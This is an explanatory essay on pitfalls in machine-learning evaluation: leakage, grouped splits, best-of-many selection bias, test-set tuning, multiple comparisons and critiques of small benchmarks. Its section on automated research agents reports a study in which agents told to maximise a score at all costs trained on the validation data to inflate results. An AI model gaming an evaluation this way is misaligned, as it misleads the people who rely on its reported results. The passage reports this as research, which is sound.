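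Sometimes no way of splitting the data into training and test sets can correct for dependence between records. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) examined a different dataset, with 18,000 recordings of ten gases from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel. The experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, and the gas could largely be identified from the sensors' readings before it arrived. A classifier can therefore score well by recognizing the batch. Testing on later batches doesn't fix this when each gas was recorded in its own batch.

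### Duplicate rows

The simplest leak is a test row that also appears in the training data. Enlarged versions of the Cleveland heart data are in circulation, and Mohammad's heart disease results come from 1,025 rows, the same number as in one of these versions. If those rows all came from the 303 original patients, each patient would appear 3.4 times on average. If the copies were also spread evenly across patients, about 97% of the test rows in a random 80/20 split would have an exact copy in the training set.

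A nearest-neighbor method could then look up almost every answer, and fully grown decision trees would do nearly as well. A score close to 100% on a heart dataset with far more than 303 rows is therefore a warning sign. Mohammad's best score was only 86.7%, so either the file had fewer copies or the settings kept the models from memorizing rows.

One line of code can find identical rows, but they are not always copies of the same record. In the Original breast cancer data, each feature has only ten possible grades, so two patients can have the same values. Deleting such rows would remove real patients and make common cases look rarer than they are. Keeping identical rows together, in either the training set or the test set, prevents leakage between the two without removing any patients, although true copies still make the dataset look larger than it is.

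Shared people and duplicate rows are examples of data leakage. According to Datta and Miranda Soberanis, Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed leakage in 17 scientific fields and found that its most common forms were processing the full dataset before splitting it and dependence between training and test data. Datta and Miranda Soberanis's own blood experiment shows how much the first can inflate results. They had 22,277 measurements of gene activity for each of 59 people and kept the 50 that best separated patients from healthy people. AUROC was 0.998 when they chose the 50 using all 59 people before splitting, and 0.711 when they used the training data alone. Choosing measurements by their variance, without using the diagnoses, caused no inflation.

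### Splitting and testing by person

Researchers need to decide what will be new when someone uses the model. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, call this the independent unit. For a claim about new patients, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 units. If the model will be used in new hospitals, the unit is the hospital. If a phone's model will first be trained on its owner's data, training and testing on the same person is reasonable, as long as the test data were recorded later than the training data.

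The whole unit then has to stay together at every step, including the inner splits for tuning. Repeating a grouped split also needs care. Datta and Miranda Soberanis found that shuffling the rows before running scikit-learn's `GroupKFold` gave the same groups of people in all ten repeats, while `StratifiedGroupKFold` with shuffling turned on gave ten different partitions.

Researchers can compute a confidence interval for the gain with a bootstrap that resamples people. They draw people at random with replacement, include all of each person's rows, recalculate the gain, and repeat this a few thousand times. The interval accounts for variation in which people are in the test set but not for variation from training, because the predictions stay fixed.

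For a significance test, each person should contribute one number, as each dataset did in Demšar's tests. Suppose a new method's accuracy gains over an old one on the nine smartphone test volunteers are +9, +6, +4, +2, +1, 0, −1, −1 and −2 points (invented figures). The average gain is 2.0 points with a standard deviation of 3.7, so the standard error is 3.7/√9, or 1.2. A paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +4.8 points.

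A researcher who counted windows instead would reach a very different conclusion. If the two methods disagreed on 6% of the 2,947 windows, the standard error would be 0.45 points and the p-value about 0.00001. That calculation does not account for nearly all of the gain coming from three people.

With only nine people, small gains are hard to detect. Detecting a true two-point gain 80% of the time would take about 27 people if gains varied as much as in this example, and a one-point gain would take about 106. Rank tests also have a minimum p-value. For the Wilcoxon test with six people, the two-sided minimum is 0.031 (Santos, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Subject-Held-Out Evaluation of Deep Ground Reaction Force Estimators Across Two Laboratories*). With nine people it is 0.004, reached only if the new method wins on every person.

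Rankings from so few people are also unstable. The neural network that ranked first in Pebrianto's grouped cross-validation ranked sixth of eight on the official split, which has nine test volunteers. Testing on each of the 30 volunteers in turn uses the data better. In the invented example, the standard error of the gain would fall from 1.2 to 0.7 points, or to about 1.0 with Nadeau and Bengio's correction for shared training data. Researchers would still need the official split to compare their results with published ones.

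The smartphone volunteers were all under 50, so no split of their data can show how well a model works for people in their eighties. Results may not carry over to another laboratory either. Santos and colleagues trained models to estimate the forces under people's feet from motion-capture recordings of six people in one laboratory and ten in another. Splitting by trial instead of by person overstated R² by 0.04 to 0.19. The models worked on new people from their own laboratory, but on the other laboratory's data they did worse than predicting the average.

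## Reporting the best of many runs

A researcher who runs an experiment ten times and reports the highest score has used the test rows to choose the run, so the score tends to be too high. This selection bias can easily exceed a gain of one or two points. Grouped splits don't prevent it, because they only keep information about the test rows out of the training data.

### How far the best score lies above the average

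If ten methods have the same true accuracy and their scores vary independently around it in a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true accuracy. With a standard deviation of 3 points, reporting the best of the ten scores overstates that method's accuracy by about 4.6 points on average.

| Scores to choose from | Best score above the average (standard deviations) | With a standard deviation of 3 points |
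|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

The same thing happens with splits of one dataset. In the running example, the scores from different 80/20 splits had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so the best of ten splits would beat their average by about 4.9 points.

The bias is smaller when the scores are correlated. Methods tested on the same cases tend to do well or badly together, and a choice among them can exploit only the part of the noise that differs between them. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ, then for ten scores

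overstatement = 1.54 × standard deviation × √(1 − ρ).

With a standard deviation of 3 points, this gives 3.3 points when ρ is 0.5 and 1.5 points when ρ is 0.9.

When methods share a test set of n cases, we can calculate the bias from how often they disagree. If every pair disagrees on a fraction q of the cases, the noise specific to each method has a standard deviation of √(q/(2n)). The next table gives the bias for ten equally good variants of a method and 154 test cases.

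| Cases on which two variants disagree (%) | Overstatement from reporting the best of ten (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.9 |

Ten variants that differ on only one case in 20 are therefore enough to produce a two-point gain by chance.

### Where the choice enters

The random seed is the easiest thing to vary when picking the best of many runs. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) compared correct and deliberately flawed versions of 5-fold cross-validation on 2,047 two-class datasets, most of them from OpenML. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised a random forest's AUROC by an average of 0.016, and the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. Logistic regression gained nothing because it makes no random choices. In another of Roth's experiments, the effect of ten seeds was 0.045, so its size depends on the setup.

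Roth also cut larger datasets down to various sizes and measured two kinds of selection.

| Rows | Inflation of AUROC from the best of ten seeds | Inflation from choosing settings by test score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.137 | 0.115 |
| 200 | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.048 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.036 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.039 |

The last two rows come from a different group of datasets, which may explain part of the sudden drop in the seed column. The last column levels off because it includes some real improvement. Roth compared the chosen settings with random ones, and some settings really are better than others.

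Tuning on the test set is more common than textbooks suggest. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) list several widely used image and language models whose published code does it. To measure the effect, they trained 36,000 models, using eight network designs on each of five tasks. For each design and task, they drew 30 random splits, tried 30 random settings on each split, and picked the best setting once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy.

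Choosing by test accuracy added 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small photographs. On the smallest task, 2,767 pairs of sentences, it added 1.3 to 2.8 points. The researchers call the effect mild because it was usually smaller than the standard deviation between runs. But this bias always favors the method that got the extra tuning, so it doesn't average out over many runs as noise does. On the small tasks, the bias was about as large as the gains that many papers report.

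Most of the harm came from tuning competing designs on different data. Only two of the 40 designs changed places in the rankings when the researchers tuned every design on the test set, but 18 overtook a rival when the researchers tuned one design on the test set and its rivals on validation data.

A new method can also get an unfair advantage without any contact with the test data if its inventors tune it carefully but run the older methods with default settings. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study of image classification with little data, where an ordinary network beat several specialized methods after researchers tuned three of its settings. A gain over an untuned baseline may therefore come from the tuning instead of the new idea.

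Choosing features before splitting lets the test rows influence which features the model sees. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a chapter of an online textbook, explains that resampling then cannot measure the effect of the selection, because every resample uses features already chosen with all the data. In the blood experiment described earlier, this mistake made a mediocre model look almost perfect. Roth found that it had almost no effect on typical tables, but raised AUROC by an average of 0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. It should therefore matter little for the Pima data, which have 96 rows per feature.

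Researchers can also choose which datasets to show. Suppose they compare a new method with an equally good baseline on 20 datasets, each gain has a standard error of 2.5 points, and they report only the ten datasets with the largest gains. The average reported gain will be about 1.9 points. The new method will usually have won on all or nearly all of the ten, and ten wins out of ten give a p-value of 0.002 in the Wilcoxon test.

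### Tuning inside each fold

Nested cross-validation prevents tuning from using the test rows. With ten folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside for testing.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the other nine folds to compare the candidate settings.
3. Train on all nine folds with the best settings and score the model once on the test fold.
4. Repeat this for every fold and average the ten scores.

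The ten rounds may choose different settings, so the average describes the whole learning algorithm, including its tuning. With 30 candidate settings and five inner folds, the procedure takes 1,510 training runs, compared with 300 for trying all 30 settings in ordinary ten-fold cross-validation. Bates and colleagues use a similar layout for a different purpose, to calculate confidence intervals.

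Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the bias that nested cross-validation removes. They ran kernel ridge regression, a method related to support vector machines that had only two settings to tune, on 13 benchmarks based on UCI data. They compared tuning the settings once on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation with tuning them again within each fold. The next table shows five of the 13 results.

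| Dataset | Error rate, tuned on all the data (%) | Error rate, tuned within each fold (%) | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.3 | 27.5 | 1.19 |
| Thyroid | 3.7 | 4.3 | 0.54 |
| Heart | 16.3 | 16.6 | 0.24 |
| Diabetes | 22.9 | 23.1 | 0.17 |
| Twonorm (simulated) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.02 |

Tuning on all the data gave a lower error rate on all 13 benchmarks, and the bias was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them. Most of the biases were well under a point, but they were often as large as the differences between good algorithms. On the heart data, for instance, three methods that Cawley and Talbot tuned fairly were within 0.14 points of one another.

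They also examined a shortcut that many papers had used with these benchmarks: tuning on the first five splits and using the median settings for all 100. When they tuned all three methods fairly, the average ranks were almost equal, between 1.9 and 2.1. When they used the shortcut only for kernel ridge regression, its average rank improved to 1.2 and its lead became statistically significant. Using the shortcut for all three methods was still unfair because it helped kernel ridge regression more than the others.

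Tuning on noisy scores can also produce a worse model. Cawley and Talbot gave kernel ridge regression a separate scale for every feature, which raised the number of settings on the heart data from 2 to 14. The more flexible version looked better in the cross-validation used for tuning, but its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simple one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reanalyzed tuning results from several large studies and found that a minority of runs, about 40%, ended with settings that generalized worse than ones the search had already tried.

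### Correcting for the number of comparisons

Each significance test adds another chance of a false positive. *On Comparing Classifiers* (Salzberg, 1997) describes a study that compared 14 variants of classification algorithms with a default classifier on 11 datasets, testing each of the 154 comparisons at the 5% level. If none of the variants really differed from the default, about 7.7 comparisons (154 × 0.05) would still be expected to come out significant. If the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴, or 99.96%. Tests on the same data are not independent, so this probability is only approximate, but the expected number of false positives does not depend on independence.

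The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive is at most the sum of the chances for the individual tests, so it stays at or below 5% even when the tests are dependent. For 154 tests, the threshold is 0.05/154, or about 0.0003. The running example's test set also happens to have 154 cases, and a lead on it must be at least 13 cases, or 8.4 points, to reach that threshold with McNemar's test.

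Holm's procedure relaxes the threshold after each significant result, so it detects more real differences while giving the same protection against false positives. The next table compares the two corrections on four invented p-values.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Significant with Bonferroni | Significant with Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | Yes | Yes |
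| 0.012 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | No | Yes |
| 0.300 | 0.0125 | 0.05 | No | No |

The relaxed thresholds are safe because only comparisons with no real difference can produce false positives. If two of the four comparisons have no real difference, at most two others can come before the first of them, so its threshold is at most 0.05/2, which is Bonferroni's threshold for two tests.

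Neither correction works unless researchers count their comparisons. Salzberg argued that every adjustment made while tuning on the test data is a separate experiment, so a researcher who tries ten combinations of settings should require a p-value of 0.005. Few researchers keep this count. Salzberg cited a survey of 43 neural network papers, only three of which used separate data for tuning.

Salzberg also described a check, which he credited to David Jensen, that doesn't require counting the runs. The researcher replaces the labels in a copy of the dataset with random ones and repeats the entire procedure, including all tuning. Any accuracy above chance measures the procedure's bias.

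### One public dataset in many papers

Even careful researchers cannot correct for other people's experiments. Salzberg imagined 100 researchers who each compare the same two equally good algorithms. About five would get a significant result at the 5% level, and they are the ones who would publish. In drug testing, other teams can check such a result on new patients, but a public dataset doesn't change, and splitting its rows differently doesn't help.

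The risk is larger when researchers don't test for significance. In the earlier example of 10x10 cross-validation, the corrected standard error of a gain was 1.74 points. If 100 teams tested new methods that were no better than the old one, about 19 would see a gain of 1.5 points or more.

*Datasets used for classification*, an online collection of published results, lists about 50 accuracies for the Pima data. The highest is 77.7%, and about half of the others fall within its 95% interval (74.6% to 80.5%). The five results for C4.5 range from 72.0% to 76.0%. A researcher whose new method scores 76% could therefore report a four-point gain over C4.5 or no gain, depending on which figure they cite.

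### Why reused test sets have held up better than feared

*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains that, in theory, someone who sees each test score before designing the next model can raise the score far above the true accuracy, by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of tries divided by the number of test cases. For example, someone could submit sets of random guesses for a two-class test set, reverse each set that scores below 50%, and take a majority vote. After 100 submissions, the vote would score about 74% on 154 test cases, although its true accuracy would still be 50%. On 10,000 test cases, it would score only about 53%.

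Researchers don't normally behave like this, and studies of large test sets have found little overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public test set. Scores on a private test set decide the winners. If participants had overfitted to the public test set, their private scores would have been clearly lower. In the competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores mostly agreed closely, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Where the best entries showed signs of overfitting, the effect was usually less than one point.

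Other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and older models scored 3 to 15 points lower on the new images. Roth treats the drop on ImageNet as evidence that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. Fregonara and colleagues attribute the drops mostly to differences between the old and new images. Their explanation fits better because the models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, whereas overfitting should have lowered the scores of the most heavily tuned models the most.

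The damage is limited partly because competing models make similar mistakes, as *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) argues. Their scores are therefore highly correlated, so choosing the best one gains less. Having many classes also makes it harder to overfit by reusing a test set, according to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019).

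Small UCI datasets have less of this protection. Many have only two classes, and their test sets are far below the 10,000 cases that Roelofs and colleagues suggest as a reasonable minimum. Five of the 34 accuracy competitions on Kaggle had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. Three of these had test sets of 90, 100 and 209 cases, and a fourth had about 4,000 rows from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues excluded them as outliers because small test sets make scores noisy, but UCI papers usually rely on small test sets.

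Drug research benchmarks are a closer comparison. *Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) uses 22 public datasets on how the body handles chemical compounds. Each has 475 to 13,094 compounds and a fixed test split. The paper cites an audit of the leading entries on these benchmarks, which found that the public test sets had influenced the choice of models. According to Fregonara and colleagues, the audit also showed that a single model deliberately tuned on the test data could reach the top ranks.

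### Automated research agents

AI agents can now try hundreds of variants against one score, which makes selection bias easier to study. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks, with validation sets of at least 5,000 cases. As long as the agents saw only the validation scores, those scores stayed close to the hidden-data scores after several hundred attempts. In *Scientist World* (2026), agents improved published methods or invented new ones. A gain during development became a loss on unseen test data in only 8% of runs that improved a method and 5% of runs that designed a new one.

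The agents did worse when the score was based on little data. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32 of them. The agent developed its methods on six models without seeing the results of a seventh. Over 34 attempts, the average error on the six models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the entire apparent gain came from fitting the six models' results.

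The best score on a small benchmark can mislead even without repeated improvement. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs to find short patterns in DNA, guided by a benchmark of 15 synthetic cases, and some reached the maximum score. Among programs written in a single attempt, scores on this benchmark generally agreed with scores on a larger one of 53 cases, but not near the top. The program that scored best on the small benchmark did badly on the larger one.

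Bertran and colleagues also made their agents overfit by giving them the validation data, telling them to maximize the score at all costs and, in several tasks, using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on hidden data. Some agents had trained on the validation cases. Fresh agents given a short description of the method, but not the validation data, could not reproduce these gains.

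In another experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model beat their previous best. For that setup, the researchers derived a limit, with 95% confidence, on how much validation accuracy can differ from true accuracy. For up to 50 attempts and 5,000 validation cases, the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. With 154 cases, the same formula gives 13.5 and 26.8 points.

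## Whether small benchmarks measure progress at all

Suppose a researcher keeps related rows on the same side of each split, uses a statistical test that allows for shared data, never tunes on the test rows, and avoids every other mistake described so far, and the new method still comes out two points ahead. Critics have argued since the early 1990s that even this gain may not be progress, because the datasets themselves measure it poorly. This criticism matters because, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), machine-learning researchers now justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best earlier result on a benchmark.

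### How close simple methods come

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, tested rules that use a single feature. His program, 1R, first divides numerical features into intervals. For each feature, it then builds a rule that predicts, for each value, the most common class among training examples with that value. It keeps the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data.

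Holte compared 1R with C4, an early version of C4.5, on 16 datasets, 14 from the UCI collection and two altered versions of UCI datasets. He averaged accuracy over 25 random splits, each with a third of the rows held out for testing. The next table shows six of the results.

| Dataset | Rows | Most common class (%) | 1R (%) | C4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 54.5 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
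| Iris | 150 | 33.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 61.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Breast cancer (Ljubljana) | 286 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Hepatitis | 155 | 79.4 | 76.3 | 81.2 |
| Chess endgames | 3,196 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 99.2 |

On average, the one-feature rule 1R was 5.7 points less accurate than a leading algorithm of 1990, but a chess endgame dataset and a soybean dataset accounted for much of that gap. On the other 14 datasets the gap averaged 3.1 points, so a gain of one or two points would cover a large part of it. That makes such a gain look respectable, but it also means that these datasets leave little room for a better algorithm to improve accuracy.

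The datasets may have been unusually easy, so Holte checked how they were created. He judged nine of the 16 to be typical of real problems, or very likely so. For five, including iris and heart disease, he found no published information. The remaining two were chess and soybean, whose features experts had probably designed or selected to make learning easy, and 1R did worst on those two. Holte did not dismiss complex methods, but he wanted researchers to start with simple rules and justify any added complexity by the accuracy it brings.

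Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, made a similar comparison with linear discriminant analysis, the method that Fisher published in 1936 along with the iris data. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For ten randomly selected datasets, Hand looked up the lowest error rate he could find in the literature and asked how much of the possible improvement the 1936 method achieves:

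share achieved = (error of always guessing the largest class − error of the linear method) / (error of always guessing the largest class − lowest published error).

| Dataset | Largest class (% error) | Linear method (% error) | Best published (% error) | Share achieved (%) | Linear error ÷ best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 35.0 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 85 | 1.1 |
| Vehicle | 75.0 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 88 | 1.5 |
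| Image segmentation | 76.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Votes in Congress | 38.6 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 95 | 1.7 |
| Wisconsin breast cancer | 34.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 96 | 1.5 |

The Pima figure of 85% was the lowest of the ten. Hand concluded that the early, simple steps bring most of the accuracy and that later refinements add only a little more.

The last column reflects a reply by the statistician Jerome Friedman. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, pointed out that the linear method makes at least 45% more errors than the best method on more than half of the ten datasets. If one program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors as another, the post office pays twice as much to handle misdirected mail, even if both programs are far better than guessing.

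Both calculations are correct, as Hand (2006) said in *Rejoinder*, and which one matters depends on what it is used for. Both are also biased against the linear method, because the lowest published error is the best of many noisy results. The best Pima accuracy Hand found, 80.2%, is higher than any of the roughly 50 in the online collection described earlier, so some of its 2.3-point lead over the linear method is probably luck.

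### Gains that a changing population can erase

Hand's main argument is that a small lead in accuracy may vanish once a method is in use, even if the lead was measured on many rows. A complex method gains its extra accuracy by modeling fine details of the data. If the people it later classifies differ from those it learned from, the broad features will probably persist, but the details are likely to change.

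His evidence comes from 92,258 customers who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a decision tree and the linear method on every other customer among the first 5,000 and tested them on customers up to the 60,000th. The tree started out better, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. A bank knows which borrowers repaid only when the loans end, so by the time it could have built the two models, it would have been considering roughly the 40,000th customer, and the tree's advantage would have been gone. This example shows that a lead can disappear, but one dataset and one pair of methods can't establish how often that happens.

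The definition of a class can change too. Lenders commonly count customers as in default once they are three months behind on payments, but four months would be just as reasonable. The documentation for the Pima data similarly defines diabetes by World Health Organization criteria, chiefly a glucose level of at least 200 mg/dl two hours after a sugary drink. The organization has since changed its criteria, so some of the 500 women labeled as not having diabetes might be labeled differently today.

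Wrong labels have a subtler effect. If a fraction δ of the labels in each of two classes is wrong, a person whose true probability of disease is p looks in the data like someone with a probability of

δ + (1 − 2δ)p.

Random label errors that are equally common in both classes do not change which class is likelier, so they do not affect a classifier that picks the likelier class. They do matter if a clinic wants to examine everyone whose risk is above 10%. With 5% of labels wrong, a model that fits the data perfectly gives a risk of 10% to people whose true risk is 5.6%, so the clinic examines many people it meant to leave alone. This error can matter more than a small difference between two algorithms.

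Friedman accepted nearly all of these premises but rejected the conclusion. He argued that modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, so a researcher who expects the population to change can set it to produce a simpler model. Older methods often lack such a setting, and some fail completely when there are more features than rows. Hand answered that researchers can't choose the right setting without knowing how much the population will change. He also denied that better testing would help, because if the distributions are wrong, "it does not matter how statistically significant the apparent improvements are."

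Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, noted an exception. When only the class proportions and error costs are unknown, researchers can compare two classifiers under all plausible values, and one may perform better throughout.

In his rejoinder, Hand adds evidence from lending that came from another discussant, Gayler. A small increase in accuracy is worth a great deal of money to lenders, and they regularly try new methods, but those methods rarely reached everyday use. Friedman's examples came from science and engineering, where the laws behind the data are more stable, and this difference in experience may explain much of his disagreement with Hand.

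### What tabular foundation models change

Hand wrote before the tabular foundation models of 2025 and 2026, which now lead most comparisons on small tables. Lending data are a good new test of his claim. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUROC than the best gradient boosting method on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets. If the two were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.002. The average lead was 0.015, and it tended to shrink as the datasets grew. The lead is real, but it was measured by cross-validation, which normally draws training and test borrowers from the same period, so the result doesn't show how the lead would change with later borrowers.

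The gap between the simplest methods and more complex ones is also modest. *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.857 for logistic regression and 0.870 for TabPFN v2.6, a foundation model. Random guessing scores 0.5, so logistic regression achieves 96% of TabPFN's improvement over guessing. It also scored slightly higher than two gradient boosting methods, which had AUROCs of 0.854 and 0.853.

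Cannistraci and Vogt (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, found a modern counterpart to Holte's result. Tabular foundation models pass a table through 12 to 24 blocks of calculations. In each of eight models, they replaced half the blocks with a single linear formula, then tested the models on 171 classification datasets. The median loss of AUROC was at most 0.002. With just one block left, TabPFN-3 lost almost nothing. Averaged over TabPFN-3 and five models of similar design, the loss was largest on monks-2, a dataset where a logical rule determines the class. Few real tables resemble it.

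The newer models' lead still appears real, since one of the halved models, TabFM, beat tuned gradient boosting. The results from halving the models suggest that ordinary tables contain fairly simple patterns and that the models' advantage comes mostly from what they learned beforehand from other tables.

*Beyond IID* offers the best test of Hand's argument about change, because it splits some datasets by date and trains only on the earlier rows. Foundation models were significantly better than every other kind of method on 50% of its 142 datasets, and matched the best of the others on another 20%. They did worse on data split by date, but mostly because those datasets were large. Once the analysis accounted for size, only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 training rows significantly hurt their ranking. However, *Beyond IID* compares them mainly with tuned trees and neural networks,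 and does not report whether a plain linear model would have held up better over time.

Hand also argued that many comparisons measure the skill of the person running them, since inventors know how to get the best out of their own method. Foundation models weaken this objection, because a model that needs no tuning leaves less room for the user's skill to affect the result.

### Known faults in the datasets

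Researchers mostly use UCI datasets because someone once donated them. Several have faults that affect comparisons.

The Pima data contain impossible zeros that stand for missing measurements: 374 for insulin, 227 for skin-fold thickness, 35 for blood pressure, 11 for body mass index and five for glucose. The documentation of the copy for R points out these values and supplies a second version that marks them as missing. Dropping the incomplete records leaves 392 of the 768 women and makes the standard error of accuracy about 1.4 times as large as keeping the zeros. Hand made the general point that a method's score on data with filled-in values can differ from its score after dropping incomplete rows. When two papers report accuracies for "the Pima data", the choice between keeping the zeros and dropping those rows can by itself produce a two-point gap.

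Iris, the most famous UCI dataset, contains small copying errors. According to its UCI page, two of its 150 rows differ from the figures Fisher published. Two wrong rows would matter little in most datasets, but iris is so small that a single flower can decide which of two classifiers scores higher.

The Adult dataset, for example, describes a population that is out of date. It comes from a 1994 American census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, equivalent to more than $100,000 today. The threshold also suits some groups poorly. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income nationally, but the 88th for Black Americans and the 89th for women. A model that predicted "no" for every woman would be right about nine times out of ten. *Retiring Adult* introduced replacement datasets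 built from newer census data.

*Beyond IID* reviewed 1,128 public datasets, from earlier benchmarks and from collections such as UCI, and accepted 142 (12.6%) as suitable. It rejected most of the others because they were duplicates, did not represent a real application, or had not been published for a prediction task. Some of these judgments were subjective, and only about half of the accepted datasets had two or more reviewers. Papers on new models now often report results on such curated collections. *TabPFN-3* (2026), for instance, includes TabArena's 51 datasets among its main public tests.

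### Accuracy that nobody uses

An accurate, representative dataset can still be irrelevant. *Machine Learning that Matters* (Wagstaff, 2012) surveyed the 152 papers that appeared only at the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning.

| What the paper did | Papers | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported experiments | 148 | 97 |
| Used UCI data | 55 | 37 |
| Used only UCI data, synthetic data or both | 34 | 23 |
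| Interpreted its results for the field the data came from | 1 | 1 |

(The last three percentages are shares of the 148 papers with experiments. The survey prints the first as 93%, but 148 of 152 is 97%.)

Wagstaff observed that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any visible effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for a botanist sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom might want 99% or more. Averaging accuracy over such datasets, or treating two points on one as equal to two points on another, ignores this difference. Wagstaff made the same complaint about significance tests, which measure a property of a set of numbers but not whether it matters to anyone. Wagstaff's example of better practice is a system that detected half of the cases in which babies were short of oxygen during birth, early enough for doctors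 to act, with a false positive rate of 7.5%.

The talk was popular, but *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012), a blog post from the same week, disagreed with its view of the field. The comparison in the post's title suggests a defense of small benchmarks. An engineer can improve an engine on a test bench without knowing which car will use it, and an algorithm that learns a little better from many different datasets may help people its inventor never meets. This argument supports improvements that hold across many kinds of data, but it does little to justify a two-point gain on the iris dataset, which nobody will carry over to another problem.

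### Audits of published claims

Several audits, two of them in medical imaging, have checked how often papers support their claims that a new method is better. In *Confidence Intervals Uncovered*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2024) examined all 221 papers on outlining organs or tumors at a leading 2023 conference. More than half did not assess variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. The researchers therefore reconstructed intervals from the reported averages, using a formula they had checked on earlier competitions. The median interval was 0.03 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, three times the median gap between the best method and the runner-up. In more than 60% of papers, the runner-up's average lay inside the best method's interval.

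That last figure overstates the problem, because both methods were tested on the same images and a paired comparison would be more precise. A second audit, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025), allowed for this by estimating how similarly competing models behave. More than 80% of papers that introduced a method claimed it was better than its rivals. The probability that such a claim was false exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. A probability just over 5% is enough to be counted, so most of these claims could still be true, but the papers don't give enough evidence for them.

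Other reviews found related weaknesses. Eve and colleagues cite a review of 62 studies that used machine learning on chest images of COVID-19 patients. Most had a high risk of bias, and testing on a single held-out set was one of the three main causes. Weak testing is older than deep learning. Salzberg describes a 1996 survey of nearly 200 papers on neural networks. It found that 29% of the new algorithms had not been tried on any real problem and only 8% had been compared with more than one alternative on real data.

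Salzberg cites Holte's collection of published results on UCI data, which contained as many as 75 different accuracies for a single dataset. Pima is therefore not the only dataset with many older results to beat.

### What common datasets do well

Critics of benchmarks accept many of the arguments for them. Hand said that shared datasets let researchers compare new methods with old ones on equal terms. Salzberg called the demand for experimental tests a healthy development and thought the UCI repository useful for checking whether a new idea is plausible. He also warned against treating every paper as a contest. If reviewers reject a creative method because it loses by two points, researchers will turn to small changes in old methods.

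The fullest defense of benchmarks is Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt sets out the usual criticisms: benchmarks narrow research, reward gaming, invite overfitting and transfer badly to the real world. He nevertheless argues that they have driven the field's progress through a simple recipe that lets researchers do anything with the training data and uses the test data only to rank the results.

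A central argument in defense of benchmarks is that models can keep their ranking even when their scores change, as they did on the new ImageNet test images described earlier. Hardt's group tested this further with ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with deliberately different images and classes. They trained well-known network designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

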